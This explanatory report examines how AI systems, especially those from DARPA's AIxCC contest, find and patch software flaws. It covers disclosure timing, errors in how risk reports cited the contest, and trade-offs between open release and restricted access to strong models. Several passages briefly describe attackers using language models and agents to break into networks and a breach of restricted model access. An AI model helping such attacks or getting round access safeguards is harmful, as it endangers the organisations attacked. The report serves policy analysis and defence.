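There is also evidence of change outside the laboratory. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (September 2026) examined statistics on disclosed and exploited vulnerabilities. It found that AI was "measurably changing" the pace of discovery and exploitation, as well as the types of flaws found.

Defenders can reduce the danger by preparing before they publish a fix. In October 2026 a second OpenAI post about its repair program, *Patch the Planet*, described a two-month effort to deal with critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. The security firm Calif had found one of the flaws with GPT-5.6 Sol. PHP's maintainers led work on the fixes while companies including Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, prepared protections in advance. These protections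 can shield some sites whose owners are slow to update.

But secrecy is also risky. Another security company, Wiz, found the PHP flaws independently. If two groups of defenders can find the same flaw at around the same time, an attacker might find it too, before users have a patch. AI therefore makes it harder for defenders to decide when to publish, because waiting gives attackers more time to find the flaw and publishing reveals where it is.

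Organizations that update late could lose even if software becomes safer, as the following example with invented numbers shows. A flaw's "exposed days" are those when attackers have an exploit and the organization has not installed the published fix. Ten flaws with 30 exposed days each make a total of 300.

| | Serious fixes per year | Days from fix to exploit | Exposed days if installed after 2 days | Exposed days if installed after 60 days |
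|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 30 | 0 | 300 |
| While AI clears the backlog | 40 | 1 | 40 | 2,360 |
| After the backlog is gone | 5 | 1 | 5 | 295 |

While developers work through the backlog, the slow organization has almost eight times as many exposed days as before. Even when the software has half as many serious flaws as it started with, that organization is hardly better off, because attackers now need one day instead of 30. Attackers might also never have learned of some flaws if defenders hadn't found and fixed them, so a defender's discovery can do more harm than good to an organization that installs the fix late or never.

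The table leaves out attacks before a fix exists, and reducing those is the main benefit of finding flaws early. It also treats every flaw as a target, though in practice attackers concentrate on a few. Both organizations' real exposure would be smaller than the table shows (2,360 days for the slow one), but the difference between them would remain.

### Faster installation and safer code

AI can also speed up installation. If the slow organization updated after 10 days instead of 60, it would be exposed for 45 days a year once the backlog was gone, down from the original 300. Much of the delay comes from testing, which AI agents could do by installing each update on a copy of a hospital's records system, running the hospital's usual tasks and reporting what had changed.

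This is plausible, but Potter and colleagues' review suggests there is much less evidence for it than for AI's ability to find flaws. Automatic testing before installation also has the same weakness as automatic testing of a patch. An error like the one in libavif would get through unless somebody had thought to check the colors.

AI could also prevent flaws by rewriting old code in safer languages. Many of the worst flaws in C programs involve reading or writing outside the intended block of memory, as in the curl example. Languages such as Rust and Java rule out most of these mistakes, so translating a program would protect against flaws nobody has found yet. Translating millions of lines by hand has always been too expensive, but AI could make it affordable.

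AIxCC gives some idea of which flaws would remain after a rewrite. The flaws planted in Java programs included infinite loops and bugs that let attackers reach files outside the permitted folder. The seven flaws that neither the contest's systems nor the two general-purpose agents could patch were all in Java. A rewrite also has to preserve everything the old program did. Many of the AI-written patches failed to preserve existing behavior, and a rewrite has to do so across the whole program.

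According to TechSpot, Linux kernel developers have responded to the large number of AI-found flaws by removing some old drivers, the code that operates particular hardware. Removing code is easier when few people need it. Computers running older versions of Linux will keep those drivers until someone updates the system.

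## How have the contest's results been used in arguments about AI risk and access?

AIxCC appears in government-backed reviews of AI risk, company announcements and magazine features, often in a single sentence. Several of those sentences are wrong, and most of the errors make the contest sound more like a test of hacking than it was.

### What the risk literature got wrong

The *International AI Safety Report* reviews research on the risks of general-purpose AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, with an advisory panel from 30 countries. The first edition came out in January 2025, after the contest's semifinal but before its final. It described the contest's systems as capable of "finding, exploiting, and fixing" flaws in real open-source software.

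"Exploiting" is misleading here, because a system could score by crashing a program without gaining control of it. Specialists use the word loosely too. Zhang and colleagues, for example, describe systems that divided the work between a "reach" agent, which steered the program to the flawed code, and an "exploit" agent, which wrote the input that triggered the flaw.

A chart in the same edition shows OpenAI's model o1 detecting 79% of vulnerabilities in AIxCC and the older GPT-4o detecting 21%. These figures must come from a separate test that used the contest's material, because the semifinal took place in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1, and the teams together found only 37% of the planted flaws.

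Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote in an October update to the *International AI Safety Report* that "one AI system" had found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%. Those were the combined results of seven systems, calculated before DARPA corrected its count of planted flaws. With the corrected count, the seven systems together found 86% and patched 68%. The best single system found 68%, about nine percentage points less than the update reported.

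A more serious problem is that the update, drawing on results like these, said that "as a result" the time available to deal with a flaw after disclosure had shrunk to days in some cases. That time depends on how quickly attackers can turn published information into an exploit, which AIxCC did not measure. The claim may well be right, since the update also cites the NCSC for it, but the contest does not support it. Bengio and colleagues called the future of the offense–defense balance unclear rather than predicting that attackers would win. The full *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, also cites DARPA's announcement, which now gives the corrected shares.

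Adkins, Evron and Schneier exaggerated the results in their October 2025 essay on Schneier on Security. They wrote that the teams had found 54 "new vulnerabilities in a target system, in four hours (of compute)". The organizers had planted all 54 and had spread the planted flaws over 17 projects. The four-hour figure does not appear in DARPA's announcement, and it is implausible if taken literally, given the amount of computing involved. The final lasted about 143 hours, and Zhang and colleagues later used 8,906 processor-hours to run ordinary fuzzers on the contest's flaws.

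The essay's argument about attackers barely depends on its sentence about the contest, in which nobody attacked anything. Its other examples support the argument better. One is malware that Ukraine's computer emergency team discovered in July 2025, which used a language model to generate commands during an attack. Another is a criminal who used Claude to break into networks, steal passwords and work out how much money to demand.

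With the errors corrected, AIxCC still shows that AI systems can find many flaws in large, real programs, including some that nobody planted, and can repair a good share of them. It provides little evidence about how fast an attacker could break in. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) of Google DeepMind divide an attack into seven stages, from researching the target to achieving the attacker's goal. They argue that the main risk from advanced AI is that it could greatly reduce the time or skill needed for the most demanding stages. The contest is relevant to their argument because one of their examples is discovering a zero-day, which can take experts months. But they also found that AI tests often neglect other stages, such as evading detection and keeping access to a network, where models could help attackers considerably.

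### The same results as a promise and a warning

Two later texts describe the contest accurately and draw opposite lessons from it. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), a blog post from October, cites AIxCC as one sign of an "inflection point" and urges defenders to adopt AI before attackers gain the advantage. Grauer (2026), in *Attack of the killer script kiddies*, an April article for The Verge, opens with the same results as an early sign that AI will give hacking skills to people who have none. (Script kiddies are unskilled hackers who run programs that others have written.)

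Anthropic had a commercial interest in an optimistic reading of the results. Its post promoted Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the company had trained to find and patch flaws. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each donated $350,000 in credits to the finalists. About 94% of the teams' spending on language models went to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Some of the post's own figures suggest that AI was better at finding flaws than at fixing them. Given 30 attempts at each task, at a cost of about $45, Sonnet 4.5 reproduced known flaws in 66.7% of the programs in a benchmark called CyberGym. When Anthropic asked the model to patch CyberGym's flaws, only 15% of the patches were equivalent to the ones people had written. That figure understates how many patches worked, because a flaw often has more than one correct fix. Claude also graded the patches itself. Still, a writer arguing that attackers would benefit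 first could have cited the same post.

Grauer's sources include members of two teams from the final. Tim Becker of Theori says that finding a serious flaw in unfamiliar code used to take weeks or months and now takes hours. Dan Guido, who runs Trail of Bits, expects intruders to use AI during a break-in to find weaknesses in software unique to one company, which used to take too much work to be worthwhile. Their companies sell security services and may gain from the alarm, but both men also know better than most what these systems can do.

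However, neither AIxCC nor its finalists' experience shows what an unskilled person could achieve, because teams of experts spent two years building the contest's systems. Other sources offer better evidence. BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* describes agents that did the hacking with little input from the user. *Cybersecurity Alarms Grow Louder* describes a Google report on hackers who used a language model to find a zero-day in a widely used web administration tool. Google's researchers believed that a criminal had planned to use the zero-day on a large scale, and that its discovery had prevented this.

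Joshua Saxe of Security Superintelligence Labs doubts that such cases will multiply as quickly as many people expect. He told Grauer that people wrongly assume criminals will adopt a new tool as soon as it exists. Some may keep using phishing or exploits they already have. SATAN, a free program that scanned networks for vulnerabilities, caused a similar panic in 1995. Grauer notes that such tools have often caused less trouble than people predicted.

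Figures for 2026 give Saxe some support. *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research*, a survey from November 2026, found that the number of CVE records had more than doubled that year, but that the time from a flaw's disclosure to a listed attack had not noticeably changed. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, had told Grauer that the time from announcement to available exploit code was now "pretty much zero". Both could be true because, as Saxe argues, an exploit can exist without anyone using it. But lists of attacks omit undetected ones, and Google's threat analysts had reported in September that AI was changing the pace of exploitation.

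### Publishing the contest's systems

DARPA required the finalists to publish their systems as open-source software, and four of the seven did so on the day it announced the results. Winchell, DARPA's director, said this made the tools immediately available to defenders when attackers were already using AI. According to CyberScoop, Carney hoped that developers would use the systems while writing software and that others would improve them.

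Attackers can download the systems too. Zhang and colleagues, some of whom helped build the systems, note that someone could adapt them to write exploits, use the paper's comparison of techniques to build better attack tools, or, before patches reach users, exploit the real flaws the teams discovered. To reduce the last risk, the organizers reported these flaws to maintainers privately. They keep the details secret until a fix is out or a standard 90-day period has passed.

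Zhang and colleagues answer the wider concern by arguing that the systems also repair flaws, so defenders can fix them before attackers exploit them. This is only partly convincing, because an attacker can use the part that finds flaws and ignore the part that patches them, and the systems patched only about half of the real flaws they found. But the published systems offer more to maintainers than to intruders, provided maintainers use them, because a maintainer may get a finished patch, while an intruder gets a crashing input and still has to build an exploit.

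The best-documented users so far are the teams that built the systems. After the final, DARPA offered them $1.4 million in more prizes for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database SQLite. DARPA paid out $830,000, an average of $10,000 per flaw, and the teams have continued to find flaws since the payments ended. These results are good evidence that the technology works outside the contest, but not that maintainers would run it themselves.

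Other organizations have been slower to take part. Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five critical infrastructure operators. Theori researcher Tyler Nighswander said some firms did not understand how the technology would work on their equipment, some thought their own staff were good enough, and others could not get permission. Trail of Bits had more success working with the US Department of Health and Human Services to fix flaws in medical devices, but it had to build an entirely new system. Devices usually run code in binary form, which is harder for language models to read than the source code used in the contest.

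Attackers have easier options than these resource-intensive systems. The amateur in BGR's account used commercial agents, and many of the attackers the NCSC described used cheap open models.

The published systems also did not include the language models they relied on. Almost all the systems used commercial models, whose makers can monitor users and refuse requests. Only one team used an open model it had adapted itself, so the contest provides little evidence of how well the systems would work without commercial models. Becker expects sophisticated attackers to run open-weight models on their own machines so that AI companies cannot see their exploits. For now, though, the companies that make the best models decide who can use them.

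### Restricting the strongest models

One way to help defenders without helping attackers would be to train a model only in defensive skills. Anthropic tried something close to this with Sonnet 4.5. It focused on finding and patching flaws and avoided work that clearly favored attackers, such as training the model to write malware. But about six months later, Mythos Preview became skilled with exploits without being specifically trained for it. If general improvements bring offensive skills anyway, companies have to rely more on controlling who can use a model and for what.

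Anthropic therefore restricted access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, whose partners include major finance and technology companies, according to WashU (2026), the news service of Washington University in St. Louis. A week after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a less restricted model, Claude Opus 4.7, with safeguards meant to block malicious security requests. Security professionals who want to use Opus 4.7 for defense can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. OpenAI has a similar program, Trusted Access for Cyber.

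Checking who the user is makes sense because their intent is often unclear from the request alone. A maintainer who wants to confirm a flaw and an intruder who wants to exploit it may both ask for an input that triggers it.

| Approach | Who gets the tool first | What has to be true for defenders to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Open release (AIxCC) | Everyone at once | Defenders use it more, or to better effect, than attackers do |
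| Selected partners (Project Glasswing) | Chosen companies and open-source developers | They find the important flaws, and users install the fixes, before attackers get a similar tool |
| Verified users (Cyber Verification Program) | Approved professionals, for work that the safeguards might block | The company can tell defenders from attackers |

Progress in cheaper models challenges the second assumption. Johnson's *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (August 2026) reported growing concern among researchers about models below the top tier. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) goes further, arguing that most of today's AI systems can carry out attacks automatically.

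Theori also told Grauer that Xint, its commercial tool, found every bug that Mythos Preview had found in the same code, plus 12 zero-days that Anthropic had not announced. If so, restricting Mythos Preview did not prevent others from being able to find those flaws. However, Theori has a commercial interest in the claim, and searching code in which another model has already found serious flaws is easier than deciding where to look. The comparison also covers only finding flaws, whereas Mythos Preview's most striking improvement was in exploiting them. Restrictions could still delay attackers' access to that ability.

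Restrictions may not delay access for everyone. In April, Fortune (2026) reported a breach involving Mythos that relied on insider access, automated web searches and ingenuity.

The main objection to restricted access is that it leaves out small defenders. A hospital outside Project Glasswing still benefits when a partner finds a flaw in Linux or a web browser, as long as the hospital installs the fix. But partners are unlikely to search a program that only this hospital uses, and Guido expects attackers to target that kind of software.

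Organizations don't need permission to use openly released tools, which may also save them money. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits told Cybersecurity Dive that a company could spend $50,000 or $75,000 searching its code with Claude and find only unimportant bugs. Brunson's company makes one of the cheaper alternatives, but a hospital with no security engineers may still be unable to use it. Such a hospital would probably gain more from having someone else search for bugs, as Trail of Bits does for medical devices, than from being allowed to use either kind of tool itself.
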